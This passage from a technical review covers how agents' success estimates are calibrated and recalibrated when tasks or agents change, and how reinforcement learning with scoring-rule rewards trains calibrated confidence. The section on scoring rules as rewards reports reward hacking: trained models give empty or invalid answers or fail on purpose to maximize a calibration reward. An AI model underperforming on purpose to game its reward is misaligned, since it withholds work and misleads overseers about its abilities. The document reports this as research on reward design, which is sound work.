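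Success predictions were wrong more often for agents that succeeded less often overall (rank correlation −0.79, or −0.71 without Gemini 3 Pro). An owner who knows that a new agent is weaker than those used for fitting can therefore expect more false success predictions, even though the standard correction doesn't remove them.

When Cao raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975, GPT-5 mini's corrected gap grew from 0.113 to 0.170. With the stricter threshold, the owner would stop far fewer runs, and the predictions would fall further short of their stated confidence.

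#### How general the errors are

Most agents had smaller errors. To compare agents fairly, Cao left out two at a time and applied one predictor, fitted on the remaining eight, to both. The typical difference between two agents' corrected gaps was 0.018 for success predictions, over all 45 pairs, and 0.039 for failure predictions, over the 35 pairs with enough data. Both were below 0.05, the threshold Cao had set in advance for calling the errors widespread.

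The errors for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted whichever other agent Cao left out, so they don't depend on one particular training set. However, each repetition reused the same runs of the same agent, so nine results in the same direction are not independent confirmations. Cao also chose these two errors after checking 20 combinations of agent and prediction, which favours errors that were large by chance. This is a bigger concern for Claude Opus 4.6, whose original error is based on about 6 wrong predictions out of 41. Cao's 95% interval for its corrected gap was 0.051 to 0.149, compared with 0.117 to 0.159 for GPT-5 mini.

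Results on the second benchmark, TerminalBench, were inconclusive. Cao used runs from 29 models in a single scaffold, again leaving out one model at a time. The predictor never reached 0.95 confidence in success for GPT-5 mini, so no gap could be measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, it stopped 45 runs as failures, and 80% of them did fail. The corrected gap was 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256. That interval is compatible both with no error and with a larger error than on SWE-bench Verified.

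For most of the other models, the failure predictions transferred well. Among the 27 models with enough predictions, the median size of the corrected gap was 0.010. The only clear large error was instead an underestimate, for Gemini 3 Pro. All 23 of its runs that the predictor stopped as failures did fail, while the corrected estimates averaged 0.894. This is good evidence that outcome predictions can stay calibrated for an unfamiliar agent, at least when someone knows its true base rate, which an owner trying out a new agent usually doesn't.

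The audit also gave the predictor an advantage that the owner in the opening example would lack. All ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks, so the predictor was fitted on nine agents' results on each task before it was tested on the tenth agent. Its features include the words of the task description, so it could learn which tasks were hard instead of which signs in a run indicate trouble. Knowledge of which tasks are hard would be missing in an unfamiliar codebase. The audit therefore tested new agents on familiar tasks, and its small average gaps may not hold for new tasks.

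### Probes on internal activations

A probe that reads a model's activations is harder to move to a new agent than either of these methods. A step count or an error message means the same thing for every agent, but the 300th activation in one model has no particular relation to the 300th in another, and the models may have different numbers of activations. Anyone who switches models therefore has to collect new outcomes and fit a new probe.

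A probe can also become out of date when the same model is trained further. This is easier to miss because the number and layout of the activations usually stay the same, so the old probe still produces an estimate. In Ren and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the AUROC of an activation-based method fell to chance after training.

Probes also have many more inputs than Zhang and colleagues' 48 features. The recipe in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses 2,048 activations. With only 500 labelled runs, a logistic regression without a penalty can almost always separate successes from failures perfectly, and infinitely many sets of weights do so. Some of these sets may rely on the subject or format of the source tasks instead of signs of failure, and the source runs alone aren't enough to tell which sets will work elsewhere. A penalty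 on large weights reduces overfitting but doesn't remove this ambiguity.

On new tasks, a probe can still rank attempts well by their chance of success while its probabilities are too high or too low overall, because its intercept was fitted to the success rate on the original tasks. Kadavath and colleagues saw this when they tested their trivia-trained model on arithmetic, although they had trained a whole model rather than a small classifier. A high AUROC in a new domain shows that the activations still carry information about success, but the probe's user would still have to check outcomes there before treating an estimate of 0.8 as an 80% chance.

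Summaries of internal signals may transfer better than raw activations. The confidence estimates in *MICE for CATs* transferred to new tools, perhaps because they rely on similarity scores, which keep their meaning when the tool changes. But each estimate covered a single tool call, not a whole run.

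## What recalibration recovers: rescaling, new labels and fitting across environments

An owner who has checked some outcomes in a new environment can keep using an old calibrator or the agent's stated confidence by fitting a correction, a function that takes each estimate and returns a better one. How much calibration this recovers depends on the shape of the function and on whether the outcomes used to fit it come from the source or the target environment.

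### Three rescaling functions

Let z be the log-odds of an estimate, so that 0.5 has a z of 0 and 0.9 has a z of 2.2, and let σ turn log-odds back into a probability. Platt scaling, from 1999, fits two numbers, a and b:

new estimate = σ(a × z + b).

Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, which must be positive:

new estimate = σ(z ÷ T).

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling and found it surprisingly effective on most of their image and document datasets. Developers usually choose the parameters of these scaling methods to minimize log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

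Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original estimate rises, without assuming a formula for the relationship. It chooses the steps that minimize the squared difference from the outcomes. Suppose an agent has 20 runs at each of the estimates 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with success rates of 30%, 50%, 40% and 70%, respectively. The success rate falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives both their average, 0.45. The four new estimates are 0.30, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70.

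The ten bug-fixing runs from the first section show how the functions differ.

| Raw estimate | Success rate | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Platt scaling fits both groups with a = 0.82 and b = −1.39. Temperature scaling works best at a temperature of 5.4, which corrects the first group but doesn't change the second, so the calibration error falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

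The odds correction for a new base rate is also a special case of Platt scaling, with a = 1 and b = ln r. As long as a is positive, all these functions except isotonic regression keep the runs in the same order, so they can't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties.

### Why temperature scaling cannot cross 0.5

Temperature scaling divides an estimate's log-odds by a positive number T. This doesn't change their sign, so the estimate can move toward 0.5 or away from it but can't cross it. If every estimate is above 0.5, the average therefore stays above 0.5 for any T. If only 10% of those runs succeed, the average estimate exceeds the success rate by more than 0.4, and the ECE is at least as large as that gap.

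Platt scaling has no such limit. If every estimate is 0.9 and 10% of runs succeed, setting a to 1 and b to −4.4 lowers every estimate to 0.1.

The limit matters less for the classifiers that Guo and colleagues had in mind, which can have many more categories than the two in a success estimate (success and failure). Their version divides every category's score by T, so with 100 categories the confidence in the top one can fall almost to 0.01.

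Results from Zhang and colleagues illustrate this limit. They rescaled the average token probability of an agent's last step with a single temperature, which they fitted on a validation set by minimizing log loss. As in the last section, the agent's success rates are inferred from the Brier scores. The last four rows of the table are based on the assumption that the scaled estimates are nearly constant.

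| | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before scaling | 0.424 | 0.686 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Success rate | 39% | 10% |
| Average estimate before scaling | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Average estimate after scaling | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Lowest possible ECE if all estimates exceed 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Temperature scaling lowered the average estimate to just above 0.5 on both sets. It seems to work much better on GPQA only because the agent's success rate there is closer to 0.5. When estimates are this far above the success rate, log loss generally keeps falling as the temperature rises, so the fitted temperature probably depends on where the software stops searching.

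This also affects how to read Zhang and colleagues' comparison with their own method, which had an ECE of 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam. Their calibrator is a logistic regression with a constant term, and their baselines did not include Platt scaling. The calibrator's AUROC was 0.644, compared with 0.628 for the temperature-scaled score, so its 48 features improved the ranking only slightly. Most of the improvement in ECE could have come from the constant term.

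The limit doesn't apply when most predictions are right. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a model that compared pairs of candidate solutions for machine-learning agents averaged 89% confidence but was right only 54.5% of the time. Temperature scaling corrected its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.345 but could not make it more accurate. Even the most confident 23% of its choices were right only 63.5% of the time.

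### Corrections fitted on easier tasks

A correction fitted on the source can worsen calibration on the target if the agent is underconfident on one and overconfident on the other. Suppose an agent always estimates 0.8 and completes 95% of short tasks. Temperature scaling fitted on those tasks would use a temperature of about 0.47, which raises the estimate to 0.95 and matches the completion rate. If the agent completes only 20% of long tasks, the same correction increases its overconfidence there from 0.6 to 0.75. Platt scaling and isotonic regression would have the same effect.

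*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports such a case with models that answer questions about images. A temperature of 0.5, fitted on clean images, lowered the ECE on other clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 and helped with most mild distortions. But it raised the ECE on severely darkened images from 0.650 to 0.756. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds of every estimate, so 0.90 becomes 0.99 even when the image is almost black.

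The same agent design can even be overconfident on one set of tasks and underconfident on another. *BALAR* (2026) fitted temperatures for an agent that keeps probabilities over possible answers as it gathers information. The fitted temperatures were all above 1 on one set of tasks, which indicates overconfidence, and all below 1 on another, which indicates underconfidence. Swapping the temperatures between the two sets would have made calibration worse on both. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, also found that fitted corrections transferred better in one direction than the other, both between datasets and between models.

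### What outcomes from the target add

Corrections fitted on the target avoid this problem, and Platt scaling needs fairly few outcomes because it fits only two parameters. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates whether answers from black-box language models are correct. With about 100 labelled examples, Platt scaling lowered its pooled ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.080. *LProp* (2026) used 103 to 123 labelled examples to fit a two-parameter correction for agents that answer questions in several steps.

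Isotonic regression can do better when the errors have an unusual shape. In the mathematical study, it often reduced the ECE more than Platt scaling did. But it also fits chance patterns more closely, and can produce extreme estimates from small samples. If the five most confident runs all happen to succeed, it gives later runs at that confidence level an estimated success probability of exactly 1.

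An experiment in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, shows both outcomes. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) recalibrated an agent's confidence and a separate failure score:

| Signal | Correction | ECE | Brier score | Control regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's confidence | None | 0.463 | 0.397 | 0.318 |
| Agent's confidence | Platt scaling | 0.006 | 0.110 | 0.318 |
| Agent's confidence | Isotonic regression | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.318 |
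| Failure score | None | 0.060 | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| Failure score | Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.358 |
| Failure score | Isotonic regression | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.462 |

Control regret measures how much is lost by intervening whenever the signal crosses a threshold, compared with better decisions about when to intervene. Platt scaling almost eliminated the calibration error of the agent's confidence but left control regret unchanged. The researchers chose a new threshold after each correction, and because Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, the new threshold could select the same cases as the old one. Rescaling therefore doesn't help an owner who can choose a threshold from checked outcomes, but it does help one who has decided in advance to trust estimates above 0.8, or who needs the probability itself to compare costs.

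A single correction can also be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of task. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out that ordinary Platt scaling assumes uniform errors across a task, and proposes fitting a separate correction for each cluster of similar cases. This would help if an agent were overconfident about redesigns but not about bug fixes. But each cluster needs its own labelled runs, and a new project may not match any existing cluster.

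When the ranking itself has deteriorated, as in the transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA, the owner needs to fit a new calibrator on labelled runs from the target. Zhang and colleagues had 448 such runs from GPQA, several times as many as the Platt corrections above used.

### Fitting on several environments

Developers can also collect outcomes from many environments before the agent reaches a new one. Pooling these outcomes gives a calibrator more varied training data, but it can make the calibrator look better than it is.

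Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven question sets. On runs from the same sets, the pooled calibrator had an ECE of 0.033 and an AUROC of 0.843, which was higher than the AUROC of any calibrator fitted to a single set. Much of that advantage probably comes from differences in difficulty between the sets. The agent fails nearly all the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and answers most of those in StrategyQA correctly, so a calibrator can rank runs well by identifying which set they came from. Using only five features that count steps and tokens gave an AUROC of 0.783.

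Held-out-environment fitting avoids this by testing the calibrator where it has seen no runs at all:

1. Collect runs with known outcomes from several environments, for example six.
2. Set one environment aside and fit the calibrator on the other five.
3. Apply the calibrator unchanged to the sixth, and measure its calibration and AUROC there.
4. Repeat until each environment has been the one set aside.
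5. Fit the final calibrator on all six.

Suppose the six overconfidence gaps are 0.04, 0.06, −0.05, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.35. Their average size is about 0.10, but an owner about to deploy the agent in a seventh environment should worry more about the calibrator having failed badly in one of the six. Running the agent a thousand times in each environment would give precise measurements of the six gaps but little more information about the seventh.

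#### The test on GAIA

Zhang and colleagues carried out one round of this procedure, fitting a calibrator on the seven question sets and testing it on GAIA's 165 tasks. The table compares this calibrator with other estimates on GAIA. It shows the reduced versions of the pooled calibrator and the one fitted on GAIA.

| Fitted on | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (token probability of the last step) | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
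| Knowledge questions | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Reasoning questions | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| All seven question sets | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| GAIA itself | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The pooled calibrator was fitted without any outcomes from GAIA, and it had less than half the calibration error of calibrators fitted on a single domain. This is the most encouraging transfer result for the owner in the opening example, because the new tasks were more complex than those used for fitting. The calibrator fitted on GAIA still ranked runs better than the pooled one and had a better Brier score.

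However, the pooled calibrator's lower ECE doesn't show that pooling is better than direct fitting. With 165 runs spread evenly over ten bins, even perfect estimates would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance, so a difference of 0.024 is weak evidence. The agent completed roughly 40% of GAIA's tasks. Someone who knew that rate and always estimated 0.4 would have had a Brier score of about 0.24, close to both calibrators' scores.

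Pooling may help mainly by avoiding a bad choice of question set to fit on. Reduced calibrators fitted on a single set had an ECE on GAIA ranging from 0.134 when fitted on GPQA to 0.327 when fitted on SimpleQA. The best did almost as well as the pooled calibrator, but an owner couldn't have picked it without outcomes from GAIA. Zhang and colleagues left only GAIA out of the pool, so the result doesn't show how pooling would do on a set as hard as Humanity's Last Exam, where the success rate is far lower than on the other sets.

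#### When calibration in several environments should carry over

Researchers used examples from a known environment to prepare for an unknown one before language-model agents existed. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) wanted a question-answering model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. They trained the model on one source domain, then trained a calibrator on held-out source questions mixed with questions from a second domain. They intended the calibrator for a mixture of source questions and questions from a third domain that neither it nor the model had seen. The calibrator was a random forest, a set of decision trees, with seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Adding data from another domain meant retraining only this small calibrator, which was much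 faster than retraining the model.

Pooling runs from several environments doesn't by itself ensure calibration in each one. Suppose that 90% of runs whose tests pass succeed in one codebase, but only 50% do in another with fewer tests. A calibrator that uses only whether the tests pass, fitted on equal numbers of these runs from each codebase, would give them all a 70% chance of success. That is right on average but off by 20 percentage points in each codebase. To be calibrated in both, the calibrator would need more information, such as how much of the program the tests cover.

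In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald and colleagues (2021) proved this idea for a linear setting, showing that a model calibrated on multiple domains is free of spurious correlations and therefore generalizes to new domains. The proof assumes unlimited data from each domain, and they present it as motivation for the method, not a full justification. The theorem also does not directly cover Zhang and colleagues' pooled calibrator, which minimized average loss over all runs without requiring calibration on each question set.

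*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) gives another condition. A correction that is well calibrated on every source domain is likely to work on a new domain that resembles a mixture of them. A project with an unfamiliar combination of bug fixes and redesigns could meet this condition. A two-day job doesn't resemble any mixture of half-hour tasks, however many environments they come from, so developers would need to include some long tasks in the source domains to apply the result to long tasks.

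### Corrections without outcomes from the target

In importance weighting, the developer uses unlabelled target tasks to decide how much each source run should count. Suppose half the source runs are bug fixes, which succeed 95% of the time, and half are redesigns, which succeed 65% of the time. If 90% of the target's tasks are redesigns, each redesign gets a weight of 1.8 and each bug fix a weight of 0.2. The weighted success rate is then 68%. The developer can use the same weights to fit any of the three rescaling functions.

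Weighting works only under covariate shift, and only if the source includes every kind of task in the target, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes. It also reduces the effective amount of data. Here, 500 source runs would count as about 305 equally weighted ones. If the target had only long tasks, and only 10 of the 500 runs were on long tasks, the 500 would count as 10, and if none were, no weights could help.

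*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) also combines labelled source examples with unlabelled target prompts, using 500 of each in its main comparison. Across two models and three kinds of shift, its method closed a median of 87% of the gap between a correction fitted only on the source and one fitted with target labels, and 17% in the worst case. The experiments used prompts to language models, not agents' runs.

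Ren and colleagues fitted a confidence estimator on an agent's runs from before its model's reinforcement learning, then adapted it and applied it to runs from after the training. Across four question sets, it had an average AUROC of 0.721 and an ECE of 0.069, the best averages among the methods they compared. But only the agent changed and the question sets stayed the same, so these averages don't show how well the estimator works when the tasks change as well.

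Asking for confidence in a more elaborate way can also change how high it is. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the claim that an agent had completed its task into smaller claims, attach evidence from the run and estimate the probability of each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the estimated chance of success, so five claims at 0.95 give 0.77. The method doesn't need to be fitted to labelled runs, although the researchers used a development set when designing the prompts.

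They compared it with simply asking the same model for a success estimate:

| Benchmark | Agents' success rate | Model estimating | ECE, simple question | ECE, smaller claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.24 |
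| SkillsBench | 49% | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| SkillsBench | 49% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.22 |

EnterpriseOps-Gym consists of office workflows that use many tools. The SkillsBench tasks would take a person at least an hour, so the improvement on SkillsBench is some evidence that estimates can be fairly well calibrated on longer tasks without recalibration.

But multiplying probabilities always lowers the estimate, and whether it falls by the right amount is partly luck. With GPT-5.6 Sol on EnterpriseOps-Gym, the average estimate fell to 0.15, 24 percentage points below the success rate. The effect on ranking also varied. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC improved on all three benchmarks, while Qwen's fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified. An owner would still have to check some outcomes to find out whether the new estimates were too high or too low.

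### Conformal methods

Conformal methods guarantee a limit on how often a certain error occurs, instead of producing a calibrated probability. Suppose an owner wants to flag at least 90% of failed runs for review. The owner sorts the estimates for 99 failed source runs from lowest to highest, uses the 90th as a threshold and flags any later run whose estimate is at or below it. A later failed run from the same distribution then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, even if the estimates are badly calibrated. The guarantee doesn't determine how many successful runs the owner will also flag, or what share of unflagged runs will succeed.

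In this version, the guarantee still holds when the base rate changes, because the threshold depends only on failed runs, but not when failures start to look more like successes. With the misleading tool from the earlier example, flagging every run with an estimate of 0.2 would catch 40% of failures instead of 80%.

Weighting can correct for some shifts here too. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested this on recorded robot movements by changing how common different actions were. At one strength of shift, learned weights raised coverage, the share of cases in which the guarantee held, by 35.9 points to about 91%, close to the target of roughly 90%. The experiment controlled what changed, so it met the method's main assumption by design. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the standard weighted guarantee requires knowing the true weights and holds on average over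 possible calibration sets, not for every one.

Without a suitable correction, error guarantees for language models can fail in new settings. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) chose thresholds for when a model should decline to answer, then applied them to other datasets. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a shift that weighting cannot repair, in which a guarantee obtained when a model answers alone can fail when the model also reads other agents' answers to the same question.

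Long runs add another difficulty because, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, separate guarantees for each step do not amount to one for the whole run. If each step had a 90% chance of avoiding an error and errors were independent, only 12% of 20-step runs would avoid them all. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate mobile apps, but it limits the rate of harmful individual actions, not the risk over a whole run. An agent's actions also change what it encounters next, and the survey lists guarantees under these conditions as an open problem.

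### The methods compared

Some methods restore only the level of the estimates, while others can also improve the ranking.

| Method | Outcomes needed from the target | What it can restore | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A labelled sample | Level, but not across 0.5 | ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139 on GPQA, but only from 0.686 to 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam (Zhang and colleagues) |
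| Platt scaling | About 100 in the studies above | Level | ECE fell from 0.463 to 0.006 within ALFWorld (*Calibration Is Not Control*) |
| Isotonic regression | Usually more than Platt scaling | Level; ties can weaken ranking | ECE fell to 0.022 for the same signal, but rose for a failure score that was already good |
| Odds correction | Enough to estimate the base rate | Level, after a pure prior shift | Cao audited predictions about new coding agents but did not evaluate a recalibration method |
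| New calibrator | Several hundred in the study above | Level and ranking | AUROC of 0.706 on GPQA, compared with 0.629 for a calibrator from SimpleQA |
| Held-out-environment fitting | None | Level and some ranking, if the target resembles the sources | ECE of 0.118 and AUROC of 0.647 on GAIA |
| Importance weighting | None | Level, if the source includes every kind of task | Robot movements, but not success estimates for language-model agents |
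| Adaptation during use | None | Level and ranking | Average ECE of 0.069 and AUROC of 0.721 after reinforcement learning (Ren and colleagues) |
| Estimates from smaller claims | None | Level; effect on ranking varies | ECE of 0.09 to 0.24 on three benchmarks (King and colleagues) |
| Conformal methods | None if the source is similar enough | Neither; they limit an error rate | Individual actions in mobile apps (*CORA*) |

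## Training agents to state calibrated estimates, and whether the training carries over

Recalibration corrects an agent's estimates without changing the agent. A developer who can change the model's weights can instead train it to state better estimates, and recent work mostly does this with reinforcement learning.

### Scoring rules as rewards

A scoring rule turns a stated estimate and an outcome into a number. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. The Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)², is proper. Here c is the stated estimate and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a run succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

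p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 0.3, but 0.54 by stating 0.8. Absolute error is not proper, because with a reward of 1 − |c − Y| the same agent would earn the most by stating 0.

A reward for calibration alone is highest when the agent fails on purpose and states a confidence of 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only this reward, and it ended up giving empty or trivial answers. Its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both zero. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds one point to the calibration reward when the answer is correct.

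That point is enough with the Brier score but not with every proper rule. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest agent earns an average of

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. Failing on purpose with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is better. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model had to guess which of five options would come up next, or could give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic rule gave the invalid answer nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34% of the time. They saw no such collapse when they used the logarithmic rule on ordinary questions.

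Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that adding a Brier term for calibration is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than the reward for correctness. If it has twice the weight, an honest attempt with probability p of success gets an average reward of 2p² − p, so failing on purpose scores higher whenever p is below one half. They also found that models trained with unsafe rewards can fail selectively on practical question sets. Long tasks would make this problem worse, because agents often have a low chance of completing them.

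Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. With one of them, an agent whose true chance of success is 0.5 loses 0.055 by stating 0.7 and 0.032 by stating 0.3, whereas the Brier score deducts 0.04 either way. In their experiments, the models' errors tended to be toward underconfidence, as intended. A developer who expects overconfidence on long tasks could use such a reward, but it might not lower the estimates by the right amount.

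### Rewarding a correct answer

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. On HotpotQA questions with all the paragraphs in place, its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to answer correctly. Their accuracy was similar, at 62% and 63% respectively.

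Without further training, the model trained to state calibrated estimates had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on six other question sets. This was seven times its error on HotpotQA, but less than half the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
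| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The model answered 44% of new questions of the training type correctly. Its calibration error was largest on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was furthest below that rate, and CommonsenseQA, where it was furthest above. The error on SimpleQA must be mostly overconfidence, because estimates can't be 34 points below an accuracy of 12%. For the same reason, the error on CommonsenseQA must be mostly underconfidence. Average confidence was therefore roughly 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, a difference of 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79. The estimates from Zhang and colleagues' transferred calibrators also stayed too close to the success rate in the source. Distance from the training rate can't explain all of the error, because the ECE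 was still 0.16 on GPQA and 0.19 on MATH-500, where accuracy was close to that rate.

Training on mathematics instead gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematical questions and 0.25 across five other sets, one of which, SimpleQA, had an ECE of 0.54. In all these experiments the model gave a single answer and used no tools, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### Rewarding the outcome of the whole run

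RLCR needs a correct answer to compare the confidence with. Most steps in an agent's run have no such answer, because many sequences of actions can complete the task. Hathidara therefore scored the confidence at every step against the final outcome of the run.

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a task and two succeed. All six start from the same observation, so the average Brier reward at the first step is highest for an estimate of 1/3. After twenty steps, the attempts have diverged, and the best estimate for each one depends on what has happened in it.

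Training then makes each step more or less likely according to a number called its advantage:

advantage = (outcome − average outcome of the six attempts) + (step's reward − average step reward).

The first part favours steps from successful attempts, and the second favours steps with well-judged confidence.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, with at most 30 steps per run. Each version trained for 120 rounds, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round, or 2,880 runs. The training tasks came from a pool of 45 that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. The test used 128 other tasks.

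Each of the four calibration rewards combined a Brier score, either plain or balanced to give successes and failures equal weight, with one of two small extra terms. The spread term rewards estimates near 0.5, and the dispersion term rewards estimates far from the average for the task. A control version was rewarded for completing tasks and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for calibration.

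| Version | Task success | Average confidence | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Format only | 19% | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Brier, spread | 19% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Balanced Brier, spread | 20% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Brier, dispersion | 19% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
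| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 20% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

All four calibration rewards lowered the ECE and raised the early AUROC without reducing task success, while the control changed little. The calibration reward must therefore explain most of the improvement. But Hathidara trained each version only once, so the differences among the four may be due to chance.

### How much of the improvement is a learned base rate

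Only about 6% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs, but its average confidence was 0.48. The agent could remove most of that error just by learning to state low numbers, and Hathidara acknowledges that this explains much of the improvement.

Across the versions, between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. An agent that stated that share at every step would have a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, and the four trained agents scored in the same range. Over the first three steps, about 20% of steps belonged to successful runs, so always stating 20% would score about 0.16. The trained agents did only slightly better, scoring 0.137 to 0.157.

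No version was well calibrated both early in the run and over all steps, because average confidence fell much less than the share of steps that came from successful runs. With the plain Brier score and the spread term, average confidence was 0.19 over the first three steps, which was about right, and 0.16 over all steps, about three times what it should have been. With the dispersion term, average confidence was about right over all steps but too low at the start.

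The spread term itself causes some of this error. With its weight of 0.1, it adds 0.4c(1 − c) to the Brier reward, and the best estimate is then no longer p but

(p + 0.2) ÷ 1.4.

An agent that is certain to fail gets the highest reward by stating a 0.14 chance of success. If 5% of steps belong to successful runs, the average estimate that maximizes reward is 0.18, close to the 0.16 that this version gave. The reward therefore encourages overconfidence about runs that are nearly certain to fail.

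A learned base rate is useful only where the agent's success rate stays about the same. Suppose an agent has learned to start with estimates around 19% because it completes about a fifth of its household tasks. Those estimates will be about 41 percentage points too low in an environment where it completes 60% of tasks, and about 17 points too high on long jobs that it completes 2% of the time.

#### What the agent learned about individual tasks

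A base rate can't explain the higher AUROC. Most of that improvement came from the agent recognizing hard tasks sooner. In one check with 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 0.50 at the first step of every task. Training raised the first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

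The agents did not get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen this in advance as the main test, measured by within-task AUROC over the first three steps, and no version passed. The test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training.

Training also made little difference for an owner choosing which tasks to give the agent. Keeping the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps would give a success rate of about 36% with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones. The owner could decide after one step instead of three, which may matter if steps are expensive.

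### Tests in other environments

Hathidara trained a new agent in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, instead of testing the agent trained in ALFWorld. The paper calls this a transfer to a second environment. The experiment can show that the method works in more than one environment, but it didn't test whether an agent's estimates stay calibrated when it moves between them.

After training, the agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%. On tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, its within-task AUROC over the first three steps improved by 0.07. Over the whole run, the AUROC across all tasks was 0.72 before training and 0.70 after. Hathidara could not tell whether the early improvement came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

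A similar experiment in WebShop, the simulated online shop, was inconclusive. The agent completed 0.9% of its test runs before training and 1.6% after, so only two or three tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) provides a more direct test in robotics, using models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its method trains a separate predictor of success, using the predictor's later estimates as targets for its earlier ones. The predictor worked on unseen tasks in the same environment, but not in new environments, on robots with different bodies, or when the actions had a different format. Moving an agent to an unfamiliar codebase changes the environment as well as the task, so this result is a reason for caution about the agent's confidence there, although language-model agents may behave differently.

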